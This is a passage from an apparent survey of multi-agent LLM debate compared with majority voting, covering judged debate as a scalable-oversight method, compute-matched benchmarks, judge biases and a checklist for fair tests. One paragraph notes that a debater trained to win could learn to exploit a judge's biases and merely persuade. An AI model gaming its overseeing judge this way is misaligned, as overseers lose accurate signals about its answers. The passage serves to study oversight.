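- On another 35 questions, at least one agent had the right answer but the vote missed it. The debate recovered 16 of these.
- The debate also got 2 questions right that no agent had answered correctly at the start.
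- It spoiled 6 questions that the vote had got right.

The final score was 217 + 16 + 2 − 6 = 229, or 76.3%, up from 72.3% for the opening vote. The 35 questions are the "recoverable headroom" because a perfect checker could have got them all right by choosing from the existing answers.

Zhao and colleagues describe the readout with a simple formula. Each answer has a score equal to

prior support + number of votes + verified evidence

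where prior support is how much the model favoured the answer before the debate. If prior support is equal in the leap-year example, five starts with three votes and four has one. Four beats five only if the evidence for it is worth over two votes more than the evidence for five. The formula is a way of describing the result, since nobody can observe the amount of verified evidence inside a model directly.

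To get at least one right answer to more questions, Zhao and colleagues made several hundred variants of one model by adding small random changes to its weights, the numbers it learned in training. They then picked four variants that were right on different questions, starting with one and repeatedly adding whichever variant correctly answered the most questions that those already picked had missed. One version of this method used known answers to determine which variants were right, while another roughly estimated this from how many variants agreed on each answer.

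In the debates, each agent was prompted to check its answer against the others'. The table gives average scores on two mathematics tests, GPQA, and five MMLU-Redux subjects.

| Method | Qwen3-4B | OLMo-3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Vote among 20 answers from one model | 71.6% | 58.2% |
| Debate among four copies | 74.8% | 60.1% |
| Debate among variants chosen without known answers | 76.2% | 61.5% |
| Vote among variants | 75.5% | 60.7% |
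| Debate among the four most accurate variants | 76.5% | 62.1% |
| Debate among variants chosen with known answers | 77.0% | 62.6% |

Choosing variants that covered different questions did only about half a point better than choosing the four most accurate ones. With Qwen3-4B, debate among copies beat the vote by 3.2 points, but 2.5 of those came from one subject, a set of 60 questions on morality. In five further runs of the debates, both methods of choosing for coverage beat debate among copies by 1.0 to 2.0 points. This advantage is unlikely to be due to luck in generating the answers, but the runs all used the same questions.

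Most of the benefit of the verification-aware readout came before the final decision, which was a majority vote with a judge for ties. On the opening answers, the judge raised accuracy from 76.1% to 76.5%, averaged over four groups of agents and five tests. After three rounds of debate, the same procedure scored 78.5%. So the agents did most of the checking themselves when they read each other's texts and revised. Telling them to verify made little difference. Final accuracy was 78.2% with that instruction and 78.1% with a prompt that just told them to compare solutions.

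In a separate experiment, Zhao and colleagues tested whether the agents respond to good reasons or follow whatever they read. They took correct and incorrect arguments from earlier debates, removed the answers, and matched the arguments for length. They showed these arguments to an agent while keeping its opening answer and the list of possible answers the same. Correct arguments moved the agent towards the right answer more than incorrect ones moved it away, for both models and on both tests. This is good evidence that the agents can tell better reasoning from worse, but they had mostly favoured a wrong answer at first, which may have left more room for movement in the right direction.

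Debate can also eliminate correct minority answers that a judge could have chosen. At least one agent was right on 84.0% of the questions in the opening round, 85.3% after one round of revision, and 79.3% after five. By then, the share of unanimous groups had risen from 66% to 96%. A judge choosing among only the final texts could therefore get at most 79.3% right, so it makes sense to save the earlier texts and let the judge read those too.

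Having the right answer available doesn't help if the models can't recognise it. When OLMo-3-7B debated competition mathematics, a perfect checker could have gained 3.3 to 6.3 points over the opening vote, depending on the group, but all four groups finished 0.3 to 1.7 points below that vote.

### Judging a debate about a hidden text

In the methods so far, the agents checking an answer could work on the question themselves. Judged debate is meant for a harder case, where the judge knows less than the debaters and has to work out the answer from what they write. Researchers often create this gap in knowledge by giving the debaters a text that the judge can't see.

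Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, used questions about science-fiction stories of around 7,000 tokens. For each question there was a right answer and a tempting wrong one, and the debate went as follows:

1. Two copies of a model read the story, and each had to defend one of the answers.
2. In each of three rounds, both wrote an argument of up to 150 words without seeing what the other was writing in that round.
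3. A program compared their quotations with the story and marked the exact matches as verified. The judge's instructions were to trust only those.
4. The judge read the debate and picked an answer.

The debaters wrote 16 versions of each argument, and another model that hadn't read the story picked the version most likely to convince the judge.

Khan and colleagues compared debate with two simpler arrangements. In the first, the judge answered without help. In the second, called consultancy, a single adviser argued for one answer and the judge could ask questions. The adviser had to defend the wrong answer half the time, and the judge didn't know when.

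| | Model judge | Human judges |
|---|---|---|
| No help | 48% | 60% |
| One adviser | 54% | 78% |
| Debate | 76% | 88% |

A model judge that could read the story scored 92.5%, so debate closed more than half of the gap between knowing nothing about the story and reading it. The human results come from a four-week test with 47 questions per judge. Human judges were equally accurate whether or not they could ask the debaters questions.

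A single adviser is less helpful than a debate because it can leave out evidence against its answer. The most common mistake people made with an adviser was failing to get it to reveal the important quotations. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) cites a similar finding from an earlier experiment, in which advisers often misled people by obscuring the evidence. In a debate, the opponent has a reason to produce the missing quotation. When people made mistakes after a debate, it was usually because the debater with the right answer had argued badly, often by choosing poor quotations.

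Khan and colleagues also found that the judge chose the right answer more often when debaters were more persuasive, but less often when advisers were. This is partly arithmetic. If an adviser defends the wrong answer half of the time and always convinces the judge, the judge is right half of the time. In a debate between two copies of a model, both sides become more persuasive together, and the judge's accuracy improved because the side with the right answer benefited more.

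These experiments improved on earlier ones. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) reports that short debates between people failed to help human judges in 2022, and that a 2023 experiment worked with skilled human debaters but not with GPT-4. Today's models are far more capable debaters and judges, so all of these results are now mainly of historical interest.

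### When the judge can see everything

Kenton and colleagues tested whether debate still helps when the debaters have no text hidden from the judge. They ran debates on nine tasks with 128 questions each. Three tasks had an article that only the debaters could read, five had no article, and one used questions with images that everyone could see. The debaters were copies of Gemini 1.5 Pro, and the judges were that model and three weaker ones.

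When the article was hidden from the judge, every judge except the weakest, Gemma 7B, did better with a debate than without help. But every judge did better reading the article itself than following a debate about it. So if the judge can read the source, there is little reason to give it a debate instead.

On the five tasks without an article, the results depended on the judge:

| Judge | Debate compared with answering alone |
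|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | Worse |
| GPT-3.5 | Better (p = 0.037) |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | No significant difference (p = 0.10) |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, the same model as the debaters | Worse |

If debate had no effect, a difference that large would appear by chance about 4% of the time (p = 0.037), so one such result among four judges is weak evidence of a benefit. On the questions with images, debate made no significant difference either. These results are relevant to using a judge to combine several models' answers, because such a judge usually has the same information as the debaters.

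Debate beat a single adviser on every task, but Kenton and colleagues admit that an adviser that has to defend the wrong answer half the time is easy to beat. A real adviser would normally argue for whatever it believes, so they also looked at only the cases in which the adviser was assigned the answer it would have chosen, and did the same for one of the two debaters. The strong model chose the right answer on 84% of the questions without an article.

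The adviser looked much better when it had a free choice. Judges usually followed its advice, which was usually right, and on the tasks with a hidden article this made them more accurate than a debate did. But they also tended to follow the adviser when it was wrong. In a debate, they caught far more of the strong model's mistakes, though they also rejected its right answers somewhat more often.

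An invented example shows how this can leave the overall accuracy almost unchanged. Suppose the strong model is right on 84 of 100 questions:

| | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers caught | Judge's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser | 80 of 84 | 3 of 16 | 83% |
| Debate | 71 of 84 | 10 of 16 | 81% |

Both figures are slightly below the 84% that the strong model scores alone, so someone who only wants the most accurate answer should ignore the judge. But if the judge's verdicts will be used to train the strong model, debate may be better. Training would reward 13 of the model's 16 mistakes with the adviser, but only 6 with debate.

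### Is the truth easier to defend?

The argument for judged debate assumes that the debater who is right has an advantage. A false claim conflicts with some fact, and an opponent who finds the conflict can show it to the judge. The opponent of a true claim has to invent a flaw, which the other side can expose. This works only if the honest debater finds the right evidence and the judge recognises it and gives it more weight than style.

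Both sets of experiments found that debaters had an advantage when arguing for the right answer. Khan and colleagues rated debaters with Elo, the chess rating system, in which a 100-point lead means winning about 64% of the time. They gave each debater one rating for arguing the right answer and another for arguing the wrong one. Debaters rated higher with the right answer, and the gap grew as they became more persuasive. Kenton and colleagues also found an advantage for every debater, but it didn't clearly grow with skill, especially on questions without a hidden article.

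The judge's own knowledge could explain some of the advantage. A judge that already suspects the right answer will find arguments for it more convincing, even if it learns nothing from the debate. This can't explain much of Khan and colleagues' result with model judges, because those judges did no better than chance without help. It is a serious possibility for Kenton and colleagues' questions without an article, where judges did about as well without a debate.

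Another possible explanation is that developers had trained the debaters to be honest, which may have made them bad at defending claims they took to be false. Both groups of researchers mention this limitation. A fairer test would use models without that training, or ones that had practised arguing for wrong answers.

Verified quotations also made it much easier for the judge to find the true answer. Khan and colleagues point out that without them, a debater could make up a different version of the story, and the judge would have no way to know. The same can happen in a debate with no text to quote, such as one about leap years. One side could state the rule about century years, and the other could insist that 1900 had a leap day, citing Russia as proof. A judge who doesn't know the calendar would need a source that both sides accept. Khan and colleagues suggest that debaters in other fields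 will need other kinds of evidence, such as simulators for mathematics and experimental data for physics.

Model judges also have biases unrelated to the truth. They tend to favour longer arguments, so Khan and colleagues set strict word limits. They may also favour whichever answer comes first or second. Kenton and colleagues found that this bias was stronger in debates than when the judge answered alone. Khan and colleagues ran each judgement twice with the order reversed, while Kenton and colleagues found that randomising the order was enough. Randomising stops the bias from helping one side overall, but doesn't remove the mistakes it causes. If the order is random and a judge picks the first answer automatically 20% of the time and is otherwise right 80% of the time, its accuracy is 0.2 × 50% + 0.8 × 80% = 74%.

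A judge may also prefer arguments that sound like its own. The Gemini judges gave GPT-3.5 lower scores than its general ability would suggest, and Kenton and colleagues suspect that they favoured models from their own family. Asking judges to reason step by step before deciding made them no better and sometimes worse, perhaps because they then relied on their own weaker reasoning instead of the debaters'. Holding three rounds of debate also worked no better than holding one.

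When Kenton and colleagues had a debater write four versions of each argument and use the most persuasive one, the debater became more persuasive, as measured by its Elo score, but the judge didn't become significantly more accurate. Khan and colleagues' more encouraging result may therefore depend on their task, in which the judge relied on the debaters for almost all of its information and could trust their quotations.

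This matters most if developers train debaters to win. Neither Khan and colleagues nor Kenton and colleagues used the judge's verdicts as a reward in training, so they measured how well existing models debate, not what a model learns from trying to win. Kenton and colleagues describe promising results from a 2023 experiment by Ansh Radhakrishnan at Anthropic, which trained both the debaters and the judge on questions about hidden stories. A debater trained to win could learn to find better evidence or to exploit the judge's biases. Developers can tell which by measuring the judge's accuracy on questions with known answers as training goes on. If the debater wins more often against its earlier versions but the judge doesn't become more accurate, the debater has only learned to persuade. Kenton and colleagues also suggest training the judges, because models get far less practice at judging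 debates than at answering questions.

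## Testing debate against voting at the same cost

A debate can beat a single run of one model even if the arguments contribute nothing. Three agents debating for three rounds write nine responses, and a vote among nine independent responses would usually beat a single run too. Each agent in a debate also goes over the problem several times, so it uses more computation in addition to seeing the other agents' responses. A useful test therefore compares debate with a vote, or with one longer run, that is allowed the same amount of computation.

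Whether debate looks successful often depends on the baseline. Zhang and colleagues tested five debate methods with GPT-4o-mini. The methods beat a single agent in 34 of 45 comparisons when the agent simply answered the question, but in only a few when it was told to think step by step.

### How many votes a debate costs

To give debate and voting the same budget, a tester has to know how many independent samples could be generated with the budget the debate used. *PACE* (Sajjadi Mohammadabadi, 2026) derives a formula for this that counts every token the agents read or write.

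Suppose a prompt has c tokens and a response has ℓ, so one independent sample costs c + ℓ. In a debate among K agents over T rounds, including round 0, the agents write KT responses and read the prompt each time, which costs KT(c + ℓ). In every round after the first, each agent also reads the latest responses of the other K − 1 agents, which adds (T − 1)K(K − 1)ℓ. Dividing the total by the cost of one sample gives

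k = KT + (T − 1)K(K − 1)r

where r = ℓ/(c + ℓ) is the response's share of a sample's tokens. With five agents, three rounds and a prompt as long as a response (r = 0.5), the two parts are:

- prompts and responses: 5 × 3 = 15
- reading each other: 2 × 5 × 4 × 0.5 = 20

This debate costs as much as 35 independent samples, or seven per agent. The figure rises to 51 if the question is short and the reasoning long, so that r is 0.9, and falls to 19 if the document is long and the answer short, so that r is 0.1. The formula assumes that agents read only the latest round. If they reread every response from earlier rounds, including their own, the second term becomes ½K²T(T − 1)r, and the same debate costs as much as 52.5 samples.

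Tokens are only one way to count. Commercial services usually charge more for a token that the model writes than for one that it reads, and a researcher may care about waiting time instead. The size of a fair vote depends heavily on this choice, as the same debate shows:

| What the two methods have in common | Independent samples in the vote |
|---|---|
| Number of agents | 5 |
| Number of responses, or tokens written | 15 |
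| Price, if a written token costs five times as much as a read one | 22 |
| All tokens, reading only the latest round | 35 |
| All tokens, rereading every round | 52.5 |

The budgets don't always have to be equal. If a vote does at least as well as a debate without using more compute, the debate wasn't worth running on that test. But a win for debate shows an advantage at equal compute only if the vote used at least as much. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi uses this rule to judge published comparisons. Under it, a vote among just the five opening answers can count against debate, but beating that vote isn't enough to count in debate's favour.

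### Voting on the opening answers

Choi and colleagues ran this kind of test with five copies of Qwen2.5-7B and, separately, five copies of Llama 3.1 8B. The agents first answered independently, and a program counted their votes. They then debated for two, three or five more rounds before a second vote. In some debates every agent read all the others' answers, in some each agent read only some of them, and in others a central agent combined the answers. The table compares the first vote with the version of debate that had the highest average for each model. For both models, that version had two rounds of debate, so the agents wrote 15 responses, compared with five for the first vote.

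| Test | Qwen: debate | Qwen: vote | Llama: debate | Llama: vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 76.0% | 99.0% | 85.0% | 89.0% |
| GSM8K | 88.7% | 94.0% | 81.3% | 87.3% |
| MMLU, professional medicine | 80.5% | 79.4% | 80.1% | 82.0% |
| MMLU, formal logic | 55.6% | 54.0% | 46.8% | 51.6% |
| HellaSwag (choosing how a passage continues) | 80.3% | 80.3% | 67.7% | 69.3% |
| CommonsenseQA | 85.7% | 83.0% | 75.7% | 78.0% |
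| HH-RLHF (choosing the less harmful reply) | 49.7% | 48.7% | 52.7% | 49.7% |
| Average | 73.8% | 76.9% | 69.9% | 72.4% |

Voting scored higher than debate with a third as many responses. Debate would have looked worthwhile if compared only with a single agent, which averaged 72.1% with Qwen and 62.0% with Llama.

With Qwen, debate beat voting on medicine, formal logic, CommonsenseQA and HH-RLHF. The margins were small, and the HH-RLHF scores are about what guessing between two replies would give. Still, voting's overall lead with Qwen comes entirely from arithmetic and GSM8K. On arithmetic, debate made the agents less accurate than a single agent. Without arithmetic, debate averages 73.4% and voting 73.2%. The Llama results favor voting more consistently, since debate won only on HH-RLHF and voting stays more than two points ahead without arithmetic. A different version of debate also beat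 voting on formal logic with Llama, by 52.4% to 51.6%, but that gap is probably a single question.

Debating for longer did not help. When every Qwen agent read all the others, the average fell from 73.8% after two rounds of revision to 70.5% after five. Qwen debates with a central agent averaged between 65.5% and 66.7%, well below one agent alone. Choi and colleagues offer a theory to explain why debate adds so little, in which an agent's expected belief in the right answer stays the same from round to round.

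### Giving both methods the same number of responses

Ferreira and colleagues tested 23 open models, comparing a three-round debate between three copies of each model with a vote among nine independent answers, so that both methods used nine responses. Both also used the same range of temperatures and the same 100 questions per test.

| Test | One agent | Debate | Vote among nine |
|---|---|---|---|
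| Arithmetic | 91.2% | 91.5% | 90.6% |
| GSM8K | 87.9% | 91.2% | 91.0% |
| MMLU | 69.9% | 76.5% | 76.8% |
| CommonsenseQA | 72.6% | 78.3% | 80.6% |
| Average | 80.4% | 84.4% | 84.8% |

Debate clearly beat one agent on every test except arithmetic, where there was little room for improvement. The differences between debate and voting could be due to chance on three tests, and voting was significantly better on CommonsenseQA. Because these results are averaged over 23 models, they are much stronger evidence of a near tie than results from one model would be.

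Debate and voting generated almost the same number of tokens, but debate used 3.4 times as many when input is counted too, and it took 1.6 times as long. A vote with the same total would have had about 31 samples instead of nine. Ferreira and colleagues therefore gave debate more total tokens than voting, and debate still didn't do better. The formula for agents that reread every round gives exactly this ratio of 3.4 when responses make up 80% of a sample's tokens.

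They also found that some debate transcripts had grown too long for the models' context windows, with no warning from the software, and that this had made debate look worse. Debate trailed voting by 1.8 points before they fixed the problem, and the two were about equal afterwards. Other tests with long debates may have the same problem, especially if nobody inspected the transcripts.

*Should We Be Going MAD?* (Smit, Grinsztajn and colleagues, 2024) found that debate didn't reliably beat other ways of combining answers to medical questions. Zhang and colleagues later tested a much wider range of tasks, running five debate methods on nine benchmarks with GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku and two sizes of Llama 3.1. They adjusted the number of rounds so that each method made about six calls to the model.

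None of the five methods significantly beat a single agent reasoning step by step in more than a fifth of the 36 model-benchmark combinations. A vote among several such agents usually did even better. With GPT-4o-mini, voting beat Du and colleagues' procedure on six of the seven benchmarks that allow a vote and lost on MATH, 74.0% to 75.4%. Extra tokens also improved voting more reliably than they improved debate.

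The comparison with Du and colleagues' procedure is again a little unfair, because its agents weren't told to reason step by step. In Zhang and colleagues' results, AgentVerse scored 85.6% on the programming test HumanEval, compared with 78.1% for a single agent reasoning step by step. But AgentVerse could run its programs and see the results, and a fair comparison would let the single agent do that too.

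Debate and voting can also have very different limits on the length of each text, even when they share a limit on total tokens. In their test of selective debate, Hu and colleagues capped every method at 960 tokens per question. They divided these among three votes of up to 320 tokens each, or seven shorter texts in a debate with a moderator.

| Test | Model | One agent | Vote among three | Debate |
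|---|---|---|---|---|
| Combining facts (MuSiQue) | Llama 3.1 8B | 39.7% | 40.3% | 43.7% |
| Combining facts (MuSiQue) | Ministral 3 8B | 48.3% | 49.0% | 47.0% |
| GSM8K | Llama 3.1 8B | 81.3% | 83.3% | 60.7% |
| GSM8K | Ministral 3 8B | 90.7% | 74.7% | 79.3% |

Debate came first in only one of the four cases. That win was on the fact-combining test, where a typical debate wrote 422 to 518 tokens and a typical vote only 26 to 117. Hu and colleagues describe their limit as a ceiling rather than a budget, since a method could use much less than it allowed. On GSM8K, the limit may have hurt debate, because no agent could write more than 192 tokens at a time. Ministral's vote also did much worse than its single answer, and Hu and colleagues suspect that a badly chosen temperature was the cause.

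### When reading leaves less room for reasoning

Reading can make an agent less accurate as well as more expensive. Nguyen and colleagues studied agents whose window had to hold everything they read and everything they wrote. If there are n agents, the room that each has left for its own reasoning is

window − question and instructions − (n − 1) × length of one message

Suppose the context window is 2,000 tokens, the question and instructions take up 150, and each message is 300 tokens long. An agent that reads no messages has 1,850 tokens for reasoning. If each agent reads one message from every other agent, it has 1,250 tokens left in a debate of three and 350 in a debate of six. Adding agents adds votes, but 350 tokens may be too few for any of them to finish a solution.

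Debate can still be worthwhile if the messages an agent reads are useful enough. For example, an agent might be right 80% of the time with unlimited tokens, and reach 95% of that ceiling with 1,850 tokens and 85% with 1,250. If reading two messages reduces its tokens from 1,850 to 1,250, its accuracy falls from 76% to 68% when the messages don't help. To make up the difference, the messages would have to raise its ceiling from 80% to more than 89%. Nguyen and colleagues measured the change in the ceiling for four combinations of model and task, and found that it was small and in some cases negative.

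The main comparison used five open models with 3 to 12 billion parameters and four tests: GSM8K, MATH500, CommonsenseQA and MMLU-Pro. The window size and number of agents varied, and each debate had one round of revision. Self-consistency matched or beat debate in 93% of 980 settings. In a statistical test of the same settings, self-consistency was significantly better in 57% and debate in 0.5%, with no clear difference in the remaining 42.5%. A single agent did at least as well as the debating group in 47% of settings.

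The 93% figure depends on how many small windows the researchers included. With a window of 1,200 tokens, voting led by 42 points on average, mostly because debating agents had almost no room to answer. The lead fell to 13.7 points when Nguyen and colleagues left out the settings with the least space. It was below one point once the window reached 6,000 tokens, and with Qwen2.5-7B on GSM8K there was no clear difference up to 32,000. Their results are a strong argument against debate when space is short, but with plenty of space they are consistent with the near tie that Ferreira and colleagues found.

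### Counting every token

Sajjadi Mohammadabadi measured the total tokens directly. Five copies of Llama 3.1 8B debated 250 questions from MMLU-Pro for three rounds, and another 16 copies answered the same questions independently. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi then measured the accuracy of voting with each number of these answers from one to 16, so that debate could be compared with voting that used about the same number of tokens.

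Debate scored 56.7% and used 19,571 tokens per question. This was equivalent to about 22 samples, fewer than the 35 in the worked example, so measuring a debate's token use is better than estimating it. The full vote among 16 used 13,982 tokens, and the curve put voting at 58.1%. The difference of 1.5 points (before rounding) has a 95% confidence interval from 6.5 points in favour of voting to 3.5 points in favour of debate. When Sajjadi Mohammadabadi later added eight more samples to cover all the tokens the debate used, voting's lead grew to 2.6 points. The test makes a large benefit from debate unlikely but could easily have missed a small one.

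In another version of the debate, a program replaced every message from a peer with one about a different question. The agents scored 55.0%, 1.7 percentage points less than with real messages, and used about the same number of tokens. Most of what debate achieved in this test therefore didn't depend on agents reading relevant messages from their peers.

Agents might gain more from talking if each of them knew something different. In a second task, with 200 questions, five agents had to choose between four candidates. All of them saw the same four pieces of evidence, which favoured a wrong candidate. Six further pieces together favoured the right one, but each agent saw only two of these. Debate scored 18.2%, and a vote among 30 agents with the same partial views, at nearly the same cost, scored 1.0%. Both did worse than guessing, which would have scored 25%, and a debate with irrelevant messages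 also scored 25%. Putting all the evidence in a single agent's prompt worked far better, scoring 92.5% with 777 tokens, because the debating agents mentioned all their private evidence in only 6% of cases.

Two other studies in 2026 controlled different resources, and Sajjadi Mohammadabadi summarises both. In *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, Tran and Kiela gave a single agent and the systems they compared it with the same number of reasoning tokens. Those systems scored 0.7 points lower on average over 96 comparisons. However, half of the comparisons involved a procedure that revises its own work in one continuous text, which isn't debate. Without them, the multi-agent systems were 0.2 points ahead. This is a tie, on terms that favour debate, because a limit on reasoning tokens doesn't count the text that agents read.

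In *Capable Language Models Can Outgrow the Benefits of Collaboration*, Kim, Gu and colleagues studied agents that use tools to complete longer tasks in a limited number of steps. Adding agents stopped helping once a single agent could complete about 45% of the tasks. In 18 comparisons on tests of software repair and command-line work, systems with a central coordinator scored on average 4.2 points lower than a single agent. Such coordinated work is quite different from peer debate, so the 45% threshold may not apply to answering questions.

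### A test that favours debate

Wunderlich, Kaesberg and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Reasoning Improves Compute Efficiency*, found a small advantage for debate. They tested Llama 3.1 70B on 1,000 MMLU-Pro questions with many combinations of agents, rounds and samples, using up to about 20 times the compute of a single run. The table gives the best result for each method.

| Method | Best version | Accuracy |
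|---|---|---|
| One agent | – | 64.3% |
| Vote | 10 samples | 68.7% |
| Debate | 4 agents, 2 rounds | 70.0% |
| Mixture-of-Agents | 5 proposers, 4 layers | 71.4% |

Voting stopped improving at about ten samples, so a larger vote would probably not have caught up. Debate was more efficient than voting when it had more agents than rounds. Mixture-of-Agents kept improving with more computation, perhaps because its models read only the previous layer's output instead of a growing conversation. Wunderlich and colleagues recommend voting when the available computation is no more than about three times what a single run uses.

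They measured cost as estimated running time, which includes loading the model's weights for each token it writes. With the hardware they assumed, their formulas imply that writing a token takes about 12.5 times as long as reading one. The debate that uses as many total tokens as 35 samples therefore has the estimated running time of only about 18. Matching running time is sensible for people who run models on their own machines, but it makes debate look cheaper than it is for people who pay by the token.

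Debate's lead of 1.3 points is also a difference of 13 questions out of 1,000, and each score has a margin of error of about three points either way. Debate and Mixture-of-Agents had two settings to vary and voting had only one, so they had more chances to get a lucky best score. Wunderlich and colleagues reply that similar patterns appeared with nearby settings, with a smaller model, and on a second benchmark called BBH. These results make it less likely that the whole pattern is due to luck, but they don't make the estimate of debate's lead over voting more precise.

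The experiment also shows that the money can be better spent on a larger model. No method raised the 8-billion-parameter Llama model above 53%, even when it cost more than a single run of the 70-billion-parameter model, which scored 64.3%. The experiment used compressed versions of both models to save memory, and the compression may have harmed the smaller one more.

### Why the studies disagree

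The studies gave voting very different budgets relative to debate:

| Study | What both methods had in common | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Choi and colleagues | Number of agents | Vote ahead by 3.1 and 2.5 points |
| Ferreira and colleagues | Nine responses each | Vote ahead by 0.4 points |
| Hu and colleagues | Maximum tokens written | Mixed |
| Nguyen and colleagues | Window for reading and writing | Vote far ahead in small windows, level in large ones |
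| Sajjadi Mohammadabadi | All tokens | Vote ahead by 1.5 points |
| Wunderlich and colleagues | Estimated running time | Debate ahead by 1.3 points |

Debate did best when reading other agents' answers used almost none of the budget, and worst when it left less room for reasoning. Nguyen and colleagues likewise point out that Wunderlich and colleagues gave agents separate contexts instead of one shared window. But the budget can't explain every result, because Choi and colleagues' vote had the smallest budget relative to debate and still had one of the clearest wins. Their models were much smaller than the 70B model with which debate won, and a better model may make better use of what it reads.

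Some of the disagreement is probably noise. Apart from the small windows and the arithmetic test, most of the differences are only a few points, on tests with 100 to 1,000 questions. A study that finds debate one point ahead and another that finds it one point behind may have measured the same small effect.

Sajjadi Mohammadabadi also combined the results of nine published studies of debate and other multi-agent systems. On average, the multi-agent systems scored 4.2 points lower than votes or single agents with the same budget, and they did no better in 74% of 474 comparisons. In 123 comparisons, a multi-agent system had beaten one run of a single agent. In 53 of these, the system did not beat a vote, although most of those 53 wins over a single run were small enough to be due to chance.

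The average of −4.2 points is not an estimate for multi-agent systems in general, because the studies weren't a random sample and six of the nine set out to test claims for such systems sceptically. Zhang and colleagues' paper supplied 180 of the 516 systems, and the average without it is −2.9. The audit includes Choi and colleagues' results, so it doesn't independently confirm them. The average excludes Wunderlich and colleagues' results because Sajjadi Mohammadabadi put them in a separate category for comparisons read off a published cost curve.

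Results also varied a lot between studies. If a vote scores 75%, the audit's statistical model predicts that the multi-agent system in a new study would score between 64% and 77%. A new study could therefore find a modest advantage for debate without contradicting the earlier ones. One method in the audit beat the baselines by 8.9 points in the paper that introduced it, but trailed by 2.4 points in a later study. That is a good reason to wait for a second study before relying on a new debate system.

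### Do these results apply to larger models?

Most of these comparisons used small open models, which are far weaker than the leading models of 2026. Ferreira and colleagues chose them because small models still make enough mistakes for a test to show whether debate helps. They also need little enough compute for thousands of runs, and anyone can repeat the tests.

The results for somewhat stronger models are mixed. Choi and colleagues found that voting still accounted for most of the gain with the 32-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5. Wunderlich and colleagues found debate slightly ahead with a 70-billion-parameter model. Ferreira and colleagues' strongest mixed teams did half a point better with debate, while their weaker teams did better with voting. But Kim, Gu and colleagues found that collaboration helped less as single agents improved. Zhang and colleagues tested commercial models,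 but only small ones from 2024.

Criticism from other agents may help reasoning models less, because these models already check their own work as they reason. The other agents may also see only a model's short final response. When Sajjadi Mohammadabadi gave the task with divided evidence to DeepSeek-R1 14B, 94% of the text was private reasoning that the other agents never read. The debating agents got none of the 50 questions right, while a single agent with all the evidence got them all right. This was a small exploratory test, and Wunderlich and colleagues did not test reasoning models.

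The small-model results are therefore a good reason to compare debate with voting at the same cost before paying for debate with a frontier model, but we can't use them to predict which method would do better. The comparison needs questions that the frontier model often gets wrong. It should also include the cost of private reasoning, since the user pays for it even if no other agent reads it.

### A checklist for a fair test

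The following steps draw on Sajjadi Mohammadabadi's reporting standard and on the problems in the studies above.

1. Decide before the test which resource both methods will share, such as total tokens, price or running time. Record the others as well, including the tokens that agents read and any private reasoning.
2. Save the opening answers and take a vote on them. This costs nothing extra. On Sajjadi Mohammadabadi's MMLU-Pro questions, stopping there would have saved 78% of the tokens and lowered accuracy by 0.8 points, which is well within the range of chance.
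3. If debate beats that vote, compare it with a larger vote that costs at least as much as the debate. For the example with five agents and three rounds, this means 35 samples if the shared resource is total tokens. Include one longer run by a single agent too.
4. Give both methods the same models, instructions, documents and tools. If different models debate, the same models should vote in the same proportions, and the strongest one should also have a chance to use the whole budget alone.
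5. Choose the number of agents, the number of rounds and the prompts on one set of questions, and measure accuracy on another. In a simulation with 20 equally useless designs, picking the best one without allowing for the search produced a false success 24.6% of the time.
6. Use the same questions for both methods, and enough of them. Suppose debate is right and the vote wrong on 6% of questions, and the reverse is true on 4%. Detecting this two-point advantage four times out of five takes about 2,000 questions.
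7. Read some transcripts. Check that none overflowed the context window and that the program extracted each agent's own answer. Agents often quote each other before they reach a conclusion, so Ferreira and colleagues took the last stated answer instead of the first.
8. To claim that the agents' arguments caused the improvement, repeat the debate with messages from other questions, at about the same length. If accuracy hardly changes, the arguments probably weren't responsible.

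## Why models change their answers, and when that helps

A model may change its answer during a debate because a peer helped it find a mistake, to match the majority, or just because it was prompted to answer again. The transcript can look the same in all three cases. Whether the changes help depends on how many are corrections, from a wrong answer to a right one, and how many are subversions, from a right answer to a wrong one.

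### Counting every text as a vote

Choi and colleagues have a theory of why debate added so little in their tests. In their model, each agent keeps a count for every possible answer and gives each answer with a probability equal to that answer's share of the total. After each round, it increases each answer's count by the number of agents, including itself, that gave that answer.

Suppose an agent has a count of 3 for the right answer and 2 for a wrong one, so its belief in the right answer is 3/5, or 0.6. It then reads five answers from agents with the same belief. On average, three of these are right and two are wrong, which brings its counts to 6 and 4 and leaves its belief at 0.6. In a particular debate, the belief may rise to 0.7 if four of the five answers are right or fall to 0.5 if only two are, but these changes cancel on average.

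Mathematicians call such a quantity a martingale, meaning its expected value after the next step equals its current value. The process resembles Pólya's urn, in which someone repeatedly draws a coloured ball and returns it along with another of the same colour. The share of red balls can drift far from its starting value in one urn, but the average over many urns stays at that value.

A vote on the opening answers still beats a single agent, because it pools independent attempts. In the example above, one round of debate lowers the accuracy of the vote from 68% to 67%. The average belief stays the same, but all the agents have added the same five answers to their counts, so they are more likely to be wrong together.

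The proof requires each agent's belief to equal the average belief of the agents it reads, which is true of copies that all read one another. For groups of different agents, Choi and colleagues prove a similar result about a group-level quantity. In their experiments, the average accuracy of the five agents stayed roughly flat from round to round, as predicted. This is weak support, because accuracy would also stay flat if good arguments corrected some answers and majority pressure made as many others wrong. Qwen's arithmetic results, where debate did worse than a single agent, fit the theory less well.

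A more basic objection is that the model ignores the content of arguments. Each answer adds one to the count, whether it comes with a careful derivation or is a guess. In the treasure-chest debate, 595 with correct working would count the same as 225 found by trial and error. If a right text counted twice as much as a wrong one, three right texts and two wrong ones would bring the agent's counts to 9 and 4, and its belief would rise from 0.6 to 0.69. Choi and colleagues accept that debate can help if something makes the updates favor right answers. Their theorem is therefore best understood as a baseline for cases where good arguments are no more persuasive than bad ones.

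### When one argument outweighs several

Hu, Tan and colleagues, who had panels of language models debate their verdicts, reached a more favourable conclusion in 2025 using a theoretical model in which some texts carry more weight than others. As in Estornell and Liu's theory, each text an agent reads multiplies the odds it gives to one possible underlying idea over another.

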